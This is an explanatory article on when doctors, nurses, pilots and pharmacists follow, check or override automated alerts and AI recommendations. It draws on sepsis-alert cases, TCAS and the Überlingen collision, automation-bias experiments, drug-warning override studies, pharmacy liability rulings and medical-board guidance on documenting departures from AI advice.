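# Overriding automated advice: when a professional must justify and document the decision

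## Following, checking and overriding a machine's advice

Overriding automated advice means deciding against what software has proposed, or dismissing a warning it has raised. Doctors, nurses, police officers, judges, welfare caseworkers and bank staff now do this routinely. Software gives them a score, a suggested decision or a warning, but the law usually leaves the decision, and the blame for it, with them. Legislators, courts and professional bodies differ considerably on when these professionals must check the output, what justifies departing from it and what they should record afterwards. The human check may also change few decisions and be little more than a formality.

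Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports a nurse's account of refusing to act on an automated alert. Adam Hart was working in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, when the hospital's software flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to follow the protocol by taking her vital signs and starting intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. A hospital spokesperson said they could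 not comment on a specific case.

### Advice, alerts and orders

The software in Hart's hospital produced an alert, an output that flags a case, a match or a danger for a person to look at. An automated recommendation goes further and proposes a decision, a score or a course of action to the person who formally decides. Hospitals call either kind of software clinical decision support when it gives health workers warnings, predictions or recommendations about a patient.

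An override is a professional's decision that departs from the recommendation or dismisses the alert. Verification is a person's own check of the output against evidence that the output does not supply. Hart's examination of the patient was verification, but rereading the alert and any explanation that came with it would not have been.

Checking a machine's advice is separate from overriding it. A nurse can verify an alert and then follow it, or dismiss one without looking, which is a poor override. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a check that could change the result. An official who opens every file but lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise is rubber-stamping, even if the work looks diligent.

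In Hart's case, the order came from a protocol that the hospital had tied to the alert, not from the software itself. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described a clearer example in 2023, which *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review summarised from the Wall Street Journal. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure it was wrong because it didn't account for his leukemia. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

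Whether an output is advice depends less on its wording than on what happens to the person who departs from it. If only departing from it requires permission and carries a penalty, the output works as an order, whatever the vendor or the hospital calls it. The law does not necessarily treat it as one. Courts in negligence cases apply the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances, and "the computer flagged it" is at best a partial defense, so a nurse in Beebe's position can face discipline for overriding the output and blame for following it.

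### An instruction that pilots must obey

Some machine outputs are rightly treated as orders. The clearest case is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners, which regulators also call ACAS. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and produces two kinds of output. A traffic advisory, spoken as "traffic, traffic", is only an alert. An *ACAS II Bulletin* from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reminds pilots that they must not manoeuvre in response to it and must keep to the controller's clearance. A resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", is an instruction. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow it immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instructions, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft.

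The collision over Überlingen, on Lake Constance, shows what the rule guards against. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were both at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, under the control of a single controller in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the recorders. At 21:34:42 both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend quickly. At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's crew began to comply, TCAS issued the instruction "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, as neither crew had yet told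 him of an advisory, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing also descended, as TCAS had instructed. They collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory instructions, one of them from a person with authority over their flight, so this was not simply a case of people overriding a machine that was right. The BFU counted the rules among the causes, finding the international regulations and the operators' and manufacturer's instructions on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. In its view, the system's design allowed only one procedure after a resolution advisory, and crews needed to know that without ambiguity. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' description of TCAS as "a last line of defence in collision avoidance".

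Following the advisory makes sense here for reasons that seldom apply elsewhere. The crews had 36 seconds between the advisory and the impact, so they had no time to verify anything. Looking outside was also a poor check. International guidance warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has had to address manuals that crews might read as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they see. Most importantly, the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that the two aircraft's units coordinate their advisories, so a pilot who ignores one loses its protection and also restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's system. The other crew is then worse off than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS.

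A caseworker looking at a job-seeker's score usually has hours or days to decide, may have met the person, and can disagree with the score without disrupting anyone else's software. Even pilots, who have a duty to follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS, may depart from its advice for safety, and stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over it.

### The two errors of automation bias

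People often don't check a machine's advice even when they have time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without adequate checking. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong output, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Much of this vocabulary comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it, who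 had to watch the gauges themselves. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never did.

Ignorance of the aid's fallibility does not explain this, because the students rated it about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable. They also got 88.7 events right out of 100 with the aid, compared with 83.7 without it. The problem is hard to manage because an aid can raise average performance and still cause errors that its users would not have made alone.

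Trained professionals show the same pattern as Skitka's subjects, who were students doing an unfamiliar task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

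Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists reading chest X-rays. When a sham AI labelled a cancer "Normal", radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 21% to 33% of cases, depending on how the result was presented, up from 2.7%. When it labelled a healthy chest "Abnormal", they recommended unneeded follow-ups in 80% to 86% of cases, up from 51%. The analysis covers only five radiologists and twelve manipulated cases, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

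Training does not seem to stop professionals from following a machine's wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received answers without them.

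Frequent false alarms cause the opposite failure, dismissing correct outputs, because they give people some reason to stop checking. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated to Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives, meaning that the problem they flag is absent. Policy requires staff to evaluate each alert.

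### When a departure is justified

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic account of when to depart from a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't account for the injury because broken legs are rare, so the data behind it probably contained none. A person can account for it without data, since everyone knows that someone who has just broken his leg is unlikely to go to the cinema.

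The example covers fewer cases than people who cite it tend to assume. The fact must be well established and missing from the formula, and its effect must be obvious without further study. Meehl was answering a broader objection that the psychologist Gordon Allport had raised in 1942. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life determines whether he will. That argument would make every case an exception. Meehl agreed that cases are unique but denied that this makes group statistics useless to someone who must decide without knowing all the causes. In a 1957 article he advised overriding the formula with one's own judgment when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Researchers have since studied judges who use risk scores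 to test whether professionals keep to that advice and whether their overrides improve decisions.

Case-specific information is what the professional knows about the individual case that the model does not take into account. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gives the example of how patients walk and answer questions, which rarely appears in the electronic record. There is no sharp line between such observations and hunches. Beebe spoke of patients whose skin looks or feels wrong to her. A hunch like that may well be informative and is a good reason to check, but under Meehl's test it would not be enough by itself to override a well-validated score.

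The catheter in Hart's case comes closer to meeting the test. It showed that the treatment the protocol attached to the sepsis alert was dangerous for the woman, not that the alert was wrong, and she may have had sepsis. An override can leave the machine's finding unchallenged and reject the action an institution has attached to it. Dialysis patients are also not rare in emergency departments. When the same broken-leg exception keeps recurring, someone should write it into the protocol or the model, so that safety does not depend on one nurse's refusal.

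Other grounds for an override need no rare fact:

- The input data are wrong. If someone has typed a patient's weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, or merged the records of two people with the same name, the output describes a case that does not exist.
- The case lies outside the tool's intended use, as when staff apply a model built on adults to a child. A tool can also measure the wrong things for the job. Beebe's hospital piloted a chest sensor that managers said could help detect bleeding strokes early, but it tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, which she says change late in such a stroke. The hospital eventually dropped it.
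- A legal or ethical consideration applies that the tool does not weigh. A treatment recommendation may be medically sound for a patient who has refused the treatment, and a fraud score cannot settle whether an official owes someone a hearing first.

An outsider can later confirm some of these grounds easily, such as a wrong weight. An ethical judgment can be assessed only by the reasons behind it, which is one argument for writing them down.

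### What goes on the record

Software can automatically log its own output, the time and the final decision, but a person has to make the effort to record the reasons. A rule-maker has four options for when to require reasons.

| Reasons required for | What the file holds afterwards | The easier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Departing only | An argument for each override, nothing for cases where the person followed | Following |
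| Following only | Grounds for each acceptance, nothing for overrides | Departing |
| Both | Grounds for every decision, at a cost in time and with a risk of stock phrases | Neither, in principle |
| Neither | At most the automatic log | Whichever takes fewer steps |

A duty to explain is one-sided when it requires reasons only for following a tool's advice or only for overriding it. The common version covers overrides, as with an immigration tool at the British Home Office. One decent argument for this version is that it keeps paperwork small where overrides are the minority. Having to explain also discourages officials from overriding out of prejudice or whim, and the explanations show developers where users think the tool fails.

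The objection to requiring a reason for each override is that it makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing, when people already agree too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, as writing a reason would. Even keeping a record without requiring a reason may have an effect. Bernstein and colleagues found more unneeded follow-ups when radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file than when they believed it would be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%). They suggest that agreeing feels safer when a disagreement would be on record. The difference was modest and the setting artificial, but the result is consistent with the objection.

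Requiring professionals to give reasons only when they follow the advice pushes them towards overriding it. That could make sense where wrongly accepting the advice does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, such as before an accusation of fraud, but it would also let them reject good advice without explanation. Requiring reasons for both choices seems fairest, but "I agree with the recommendation" doesn't explain the decision. A useful entry names what the professional checked besides the machine's output.

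The best rule depends partly on who will read the record. The person affected needs the actual reason for the decision, stated specifically enough to contest. A court needs to reconstruct what the professional knew at the time and whether the conduct met the standard of care, and a note made that day is usually more persuasive than a recollection two years later. A supervisor can learn more from the pattern of entries than from any single one. If a caseworker has accepted 2,000 recommendations in a row, the caseworker may not be checking them or the tool may be very good, and the supervisor can find out only by reviewing a sample of the files.

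Developers can use overrides with recorded reasons to identify suspected errors, but this sample is skewed because it excludes wrong outputs that users accepted. All four rules also miss omission errors. If the software raised no alert, users had nothing to follow or override, so no rule required them to write a reason. An institution finds those cases only if it later examines some of the ones its software never flagged.

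## Drug-safety warnings in hospitals and pharmacies

Hospitals and pharmacies have logged millions of overrides of the automated warnings that appear when someone orders a drug. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings. Researchers have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the clinicians were right, and have read the reasons they entered. This work shows fairly precisely how often overrides go wrong and how useful the recorded reasons are. The main problem here is alert fatigue, not excessive deference to the machine. People see so many unimportant warnings that they stop weighing each one.

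### From the order to the override

A doctor or other prescriber selects a drug, a dose and a schedule on a screen. Before the order goes through, the software compares it with the patient's record and with a set of rules about drugs. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe how this works at a two-hospital medical centre in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The software there drew on each patient's current and past medicines and other details in the record. Some of its rules came with the software, and the centre's own pharmacists adapted others. Most warnings result from simple matching:

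- An interaction warning appears when the new drug and one on the patient's active list form a pair that the rules mark as dangerous.
- An allergy warning appears when the drug or one of its ingredients matches an allergy in the record.
- A dose warning appears when the amount falls outside the range in the rules, and a kidney warning when the drug or dose doesn't suit the patient's kidney function.
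- A duplicate warning appears when the patient already has an order for the same drug.

The software's matching can be crude. A doctor in Riyadh who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could flag them as duplicates. Reviewers looked at 99 overridden allergy warnings for acetaminophen (paracetamol) in intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Only 10 involved a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others came from recorded allergies to combination products, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where the opioid may have caused the reaction.

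The warning then appears on the prescriber's screen. In Riyadh every warning was a soft stop, so the prescriber could cancel the order, change it or override the warning. (A hard stop blocks the order.) Anyone who overrode a warning had to choose a reason from a drop-down list and then saw a prompt for free text. Many American hospitals require less. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covered ten sites across the United States, and only two required a reason for every overridden interaction warning.

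Wright and colleagues note that a recorded reason for overriding a warning can serve as evidence in a malpractice claim, give developers feedback, and save the hospital pharmacist a phone call to check the order, although reasons seldom reach pharmacies outside the hospital.

### How often the override is wrong

At the ten American sites, clinicians overrode 91% of the 3.1 million interaction warnings they saw in 2016. Clinicians in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million drug warnings of all types over two and a half years. Override rates are lower in some places. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England, who overrode 69% of 199 warnings (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). In American primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant interaction warnings,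 clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*.

A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a warning can follow its rule correctly and still be irrelevant to the patient. Finding out whether clinicians were right requires reading the charts. In the Boston study, two clinical pharmacists independently judged 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017, using criteria set in advance for each type of warning. They agreed 92% of the time and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. At a 793-bed American teaching hospital, a three-year study of inpatients found a lower override rate, 73.3%, but only about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

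The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of warning. At the teaching hospital, it was 98% for duplicate warnings and 96.5% for allergy warnings, but only 2.2% when the software suggested a different drug or dose because of the patient's kidneys. The reverse was true of kidney warnings in the Boston units. About half of the overridden ones concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and reviewers considered these warnings clinically insignificant. An earlier, locally tailored version of the hospital's software had not shown electrolyte warnings. So a rule such as "kidney warnings matter" doesn't carry over from one hospital's software to another's.

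Clinicians seem to respond to warnings that fit the patient. In the Boston units, they overrode 2.3% of the warnings about drugs unsuitable for older people, compared with 97.1% of the kidney warnings. Reviewers judged 85.7% of the age-warning overrides inappropriate.

A worked example shows what these rates mean for patients. Take 100 warnings at each of the two American hospitals, and assume that the overrides the reviewers examined are typical of the rest:

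| Out of 100 warnings | Boston intensive care units | Inpatients at the teaching hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts the warning | 12 | 27 |
| Clinician overrides it, appropriately | 72 | 44 |
| Clinician overrides it, inappropriately | 16 | 29 |

Only the Boston study also tracked harm. Patients received the drug after 67% of the reviewed overrides, which would be about 59 of the 88 overrides in the example. Reviewers found 56 adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine, among 1,636 such cases. At that rate, 100 warnings lead to about two adverse events. Reviewers were certain that the drug was the cause in only four of the 56, or roughly one definite event in every 700 warnings.

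Most of the possible events (36) were a lengthened QT interval on the patient's heart trace, which is a risk factor for cardiac arrest rather than an injury in the ordinary sense. But one patient whose QT interval was already long had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. A clinician had overridden a warning about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's HIV drug, and reviewers judged that the override may have contributed.

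Inappropriate overrides were much more dangerous than appropriate ones. Among overrides where the patient received the drug, reviewers found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, and sicker patients might have had both more inappropriate overrides and more injuries, but adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness barely changed the result.

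The reviewers at both hospitals examined only overrides, so they did not check whether clinicians were right to accept the other 12 or 27 warnings. A doctor who withdraws a needed drug because of a false positive also harms the patient, but that decision is recorded in these figures only as an accepted warning.

### What the reasons contain

In Riyadh, the reasons prescribers recorded for overriding warnings were mostly uninformative. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%. The second option only repeats that a physician overrode the warning, so about four in five entries contain no clinical reason. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides included free text, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

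The American lists had a different weakness, which was that they included many irrelevant reasons. Wright and colleagues counted 177 different reasons across the ten sites, and 89 of them had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many hospitals used one list for every kind of warning, so a doctor overriding an interaction could choose "patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians gave irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times. One hospital offered 100 reasons, and Wright and colleagues suspect that people given a long list pick the first item or a random one. Wright and colleagues didn't collect free text, partly because they had previously found that it often contained protected health information and sometimes passwords.

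Relevant reasons can mislead too. At the ten sites, the most common reasons, about 40% of the total, were promises to monitor the patient or take precautions. Only one site had linked such promises to test orders, and only for a few interactions. Everywhere else, the prescriber had to remember to order the test separately. In the Boston study, "will monitor" was the usual reason for overriding a dose warning, but only 18 of the 41 orders told nurses when to withhold the drug, for example if the patient's blood pressure fell too low. In a lawsuit, a promise to monitor with no test ordered could be worse for the doctor than a blank field, because it shows that the doctor knew about the risk.

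In other overrides, prescribers passed responsibility to a colleague by selecting "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", although the software did not necessarily notify that person. Someone reading the chart could then think that two people had considered the danger when perhaps neither had.

Reason fields can work better than this. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times and typed 98 comments, many of them informative. Some said that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others disagreed with the recommendation or left the decision to another doctor. This is only one study of one warning, but the warning's options, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", were written for that treatment decision, while the Riyadh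 doctors chose from the same general list millions of times.

Requiring a reason can change behaviour, as a trial with antibiotic prescriptions found, but requiring one for every minor warning mostly produces filler. This matters for any rule that requires reasons for overrides, such as the American medical boards' advice to doctors who depart from an AI's recommendation.

### A block that worked too well

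One remedy for clinicians dismissing warnings so easily is to make the warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested this with a block on prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim. Warfarin can cause bleeding, and the antibiotic makes that much more likely. Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", as Penn Medicine reported. The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from a control group would be unethical.

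The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to one of two groups. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals. In the other group, the software refused the combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop". They counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

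The block succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But four patients in the blocked group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, but the ethics board stopped the trial early.

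The block prevented roughly 85 more reorders than the usual procedure would have, but it caused four delays. The trial can't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because it mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. It also counted a withdrawn order as a success even if the patient urgently needed the drug. The combination is sometimes appropriate, as for some patients with HIV, and about 300 patients a year at the Penn hospitals received both drugs. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber. A call takes longer than a click, but the pharmacist can hear the prescriber's reason and let the order through.

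Hard stops are still attractive because people comply with them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialty hospital whose software had three levels of warning. Mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The paper recommends the mandatory level for drugs that a patient must not have. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the block. They also don't show how many of the stopped prescriptions were right for the patient, which is what mattered in Philadelphia.

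Showing fewer warnings has better evidence behind it. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about interactions that are dangerous in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, this reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations patients received by 12%, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Clinicians could still override the warnings. A related idea is to suppress allergy warnings for drugs that the patient has already taken safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used records of past administrations to look for such false positives across all drug classes.

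The evidence that drug warnings help is broad but fairly weak. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 before-and-after studies. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of these found an improvement.

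### When a pharmacy ignores its own computer

Pharmacists receive these warnings too. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff at one hospital system overrode 98% of 850,672 medication warnings in 2023, and that pharmacists received the largest share of the warnings. Many American courts have traditionally held that a pharmacist who correctly fills a valid prescription is not liable for the harm it does, because the doctor weighs the risks. Computers that check for interactions have made that rule harder to defend, since they show pharmacists a patient's drug history that they might not otherwise have known.

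In the best-known case, Robert Baker was taking Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure when combined with certain other medicines. In February 1992 a doctor prescribed the decongestant Tavist-D for his cold, and he took the prescription to the branch of Arbor Drugs in Wyandotte, Michigan, where he had collected his Parnate 11 days earlier. He had a stroke that evening. The pharmacy's computer system, Arbortech Plus, had detected the interaction, but the pharmacist testified that she never saw the warning, probably because a technician had overridden it. She knew that the two drugs should not be taken together and said she would have refused to fill the prescription if she had seen it. The only record of the warning she cited was a letter "I" printed beside the price on the label, which showed that the computer had found an interaction but not who had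 dismissed the warning or why.

Baker died by suicide that July, and his widow pursued the lawsuit. The trial judge dismissed it, ruling that the pharmacy owed him no duty. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (1996). Judge Jansen wrote that earlier cases had left open what happens when a pharmacist fills two incompatible prescriptions. But she based the ruling on the narrower ground that Arbor had installed the system and then advertised it, in commercials promising that its pharmacists would know of "any possible medication interactions". By doing so, Arbor had "voluntarily assumed a duty to utilize the Arbortech Plus computer technology with due care".

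The duty is to use the computer carefully, not to obey it. A pharmacist who sees the warning, phones the doctor and then dispenses both drugs for a good reason would presumably meet that duty. Arbor's problem was that someone other than the pharmacist could apparently clear a warning before she saw it. The court also revived claims of fraud and of breaking the state's consumer protection law, partly because a supervisor testified that the system was new and still in testing when Arbor was advertising it. The court did not find Arbor negligent, but sent the case back for those questions to be decided.

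This reasoning has the awkward consequence that a pharmacy takes on a duty if it buys safety software and tells the public about it, but may not if it never buys any. In the subtitle of *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc*, Eldridge and Smith (1998) warn pharmacists to beware of voluntarily assuming the duty. Michigan judges have been uneasy too. In a separate opinion in a later case at the Michigan Court of Appeals (2005), a judge wanted to extend Baker's holding. In 2018 Judge Tukel accepted that pharmacists in Michigan still generally face no liability for filling valid prescriptions, but suggested that the state's supreme court or legislature might revisit the rule.

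Courts elsewhere have relied more on what the pharmacy knew than on advertising. In an Indiana case, a pharmacist could see from the pharmacy's computer that a customer was refilling a narcotic too quickly, and the state's supreme court held that he had a duty to withhold it (Indiana Courts, 2011). In Illinois, a Wal-Mart pharmacy had recorded Heidi Happel's allergy to aspirin and similar painkillers but allegedly gave her a related one without a warning, and she went into anaphylactic shock. The state's supreme court held that a pharmacy that collects allergy information must warn either the doctor or the patient of a known danger (Ukens, 2002, *Two high courts uphold pharmacists' duty to warn*).

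*Ignore Computer Alerts at Your Peril* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) describes an unnamed case in which a computer alert prohibited pharmacy staff from dispensing two drugs together without first contacting the prescriber. Staff dispensed both without contacting the doctor or the patient, who took the drugs for months and died of a heart attack. The pharmacy chain argued that any warning was the doctor's job, but the judge refused to dismiss the case.

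That argument has succeeded elsewhere. It comes from the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug manufacturer warns doctors and relies on them to warn patients. Some courts have extended the doctrine to protect pharmacies. U.S. Pharmacist's *Duty to Warn Fulfilled* describes a later Illinois case involving a woman taking lithium whose longtime physician prescribed the blood pressure drug atenolol. The pharmacy's computer flagged the interaction, but the court held that the pharmacy had no duty to warn, even though the state's highest court had already recognised such a duty for allergies.

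Checking with a customer before overriding an allergy warning did not protect a Nevada pharmacy from a lawsuit. Helen Klasch's prescription for Bactrim, the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial, triggered a flag because her profile listed a sulfa allergy. A Walgreens employee phoned her, and she reportedly said she had taken Bactrim before without a reaction. According to the Nevada Supreme Court, the pharmacist then overrode the flag, and Klasch complained of itching later that day. In *Klasch v. Walgreen Co* (2011), Justice Parraguirre held that a pharmacist who knows of a risk specific to a customer must take reasonable care to warn the customer or notify the doctor. Walgreens had won in the lower court without a trial, but the supreme court sent the case back because the evidence did not settle whether the pharmacy had met that duty or whether any breach had caused the injury. A drop-down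 entry such as "patient tolerated before" would not show whether the pharmacy had met its duty, but a note of what the employee told Klasch about the risk and what she replied might.

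## A radiologist who disagrees with the AI

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members are the state bodies that license and discipline American physicians, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It advises physicians who follow an AI's recommendation to be prepared to give a rationale. Physicians who depart from the recommendation should document the reason and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not have met the standard of care.

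Radiologists often face this problem because hospitals adopted AI for reading scans earlier than for most other medical work. For example, the software may flag bleeding on a head scan where the radiologist sees none. Researchers have used this situation to test how jurors might judge a doctor who overrode the software and was wrong.

### The medical boards' advice

FSMB wants the record to reflect how the physician used any AI result, although it asks for a written reason only from those who depart from the AI's advice. It warns that following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who reads the whole passage will therefore write something down whether or not they follow the AI, but one who remembers only the two examples will document only overrides.

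If a radiologist sees no blood on a scan, reporting a bleed because the software flagged one would plainly be bad practice, so the test for a good reason requires little beyond "I looked and it isn't there". The test fits treatment decisions less well, because two treatments are often both acceptable. A doctor who prefers the one the AI didn't recommend, perhaps because the patient does, can't claim that the other would have been substandard. The word "generally" leaves room for this, but a cautious doctor might still go along with the AI.

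Many AI tools are also too complex for their users to explain. FSMB would still allow these "black box" tools, but it expects physicians to give "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output, without retracing the calculation, and to explain why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Physicians can reasonably be asked to justify their decision, since they can do so from the patient's images and history, but asking how the AI reached its output is close to asking for a guess. Some tools mark the suspicious area with a heat map, which shows where the software found something but not why. The radiologist can then say only that it probably mistook, for example, a calcium deposit for blood. FSMB partly recognises this problem, since it recommends that hospitals and others who choose the tools give physicians training and reports on how each tool performs.

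These are recommendations to the state boards, not law. Delegates from the 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted them at their annual meeting (FSMB, 2024). But the boards do discipline physicians, and they can open a case without an injured patient or a lawsuit. Inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

FSMB may soon replace the 2024 advice. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026) announces a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, covering documentation and the standard of care among other things. The group met in Washington in early October, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). It will concentrate on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a physician. The 2024 advice fits these tools poorly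 because it assumes that a doctor sees each recommendation and decides what to do with it.

### What mock jurors decided

A board decides whether a doctor keeps a licence, while a jury may decide whether the doctor's insurer pays damages. Real verdicts are hard to study because most malpractice cases end in settlements outside the public record and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers at Brown University, Seton Hall University School of Law and Penn State therefore ran two studies in which they gave invented cases to ordinary adults. Michael Bernstein, the lead author of both, also ran the experiment in which a sham AI misled radiologists reading chest X-rays.

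NEJM AI published their first study in May 2025. The 1,334 participants were American residents aged 18 to 89 whose main language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed and 682 about one sued for missing a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who answered no and so sided with the patient:

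| What the participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, overriding a correct AI flag raised the share of people siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points, compared with a radiologist who had no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI, but that difference could easily be chance, so the AI's miss gave the radiologist no clear protection. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 130 people, so it could be off by eight or nine points either way.

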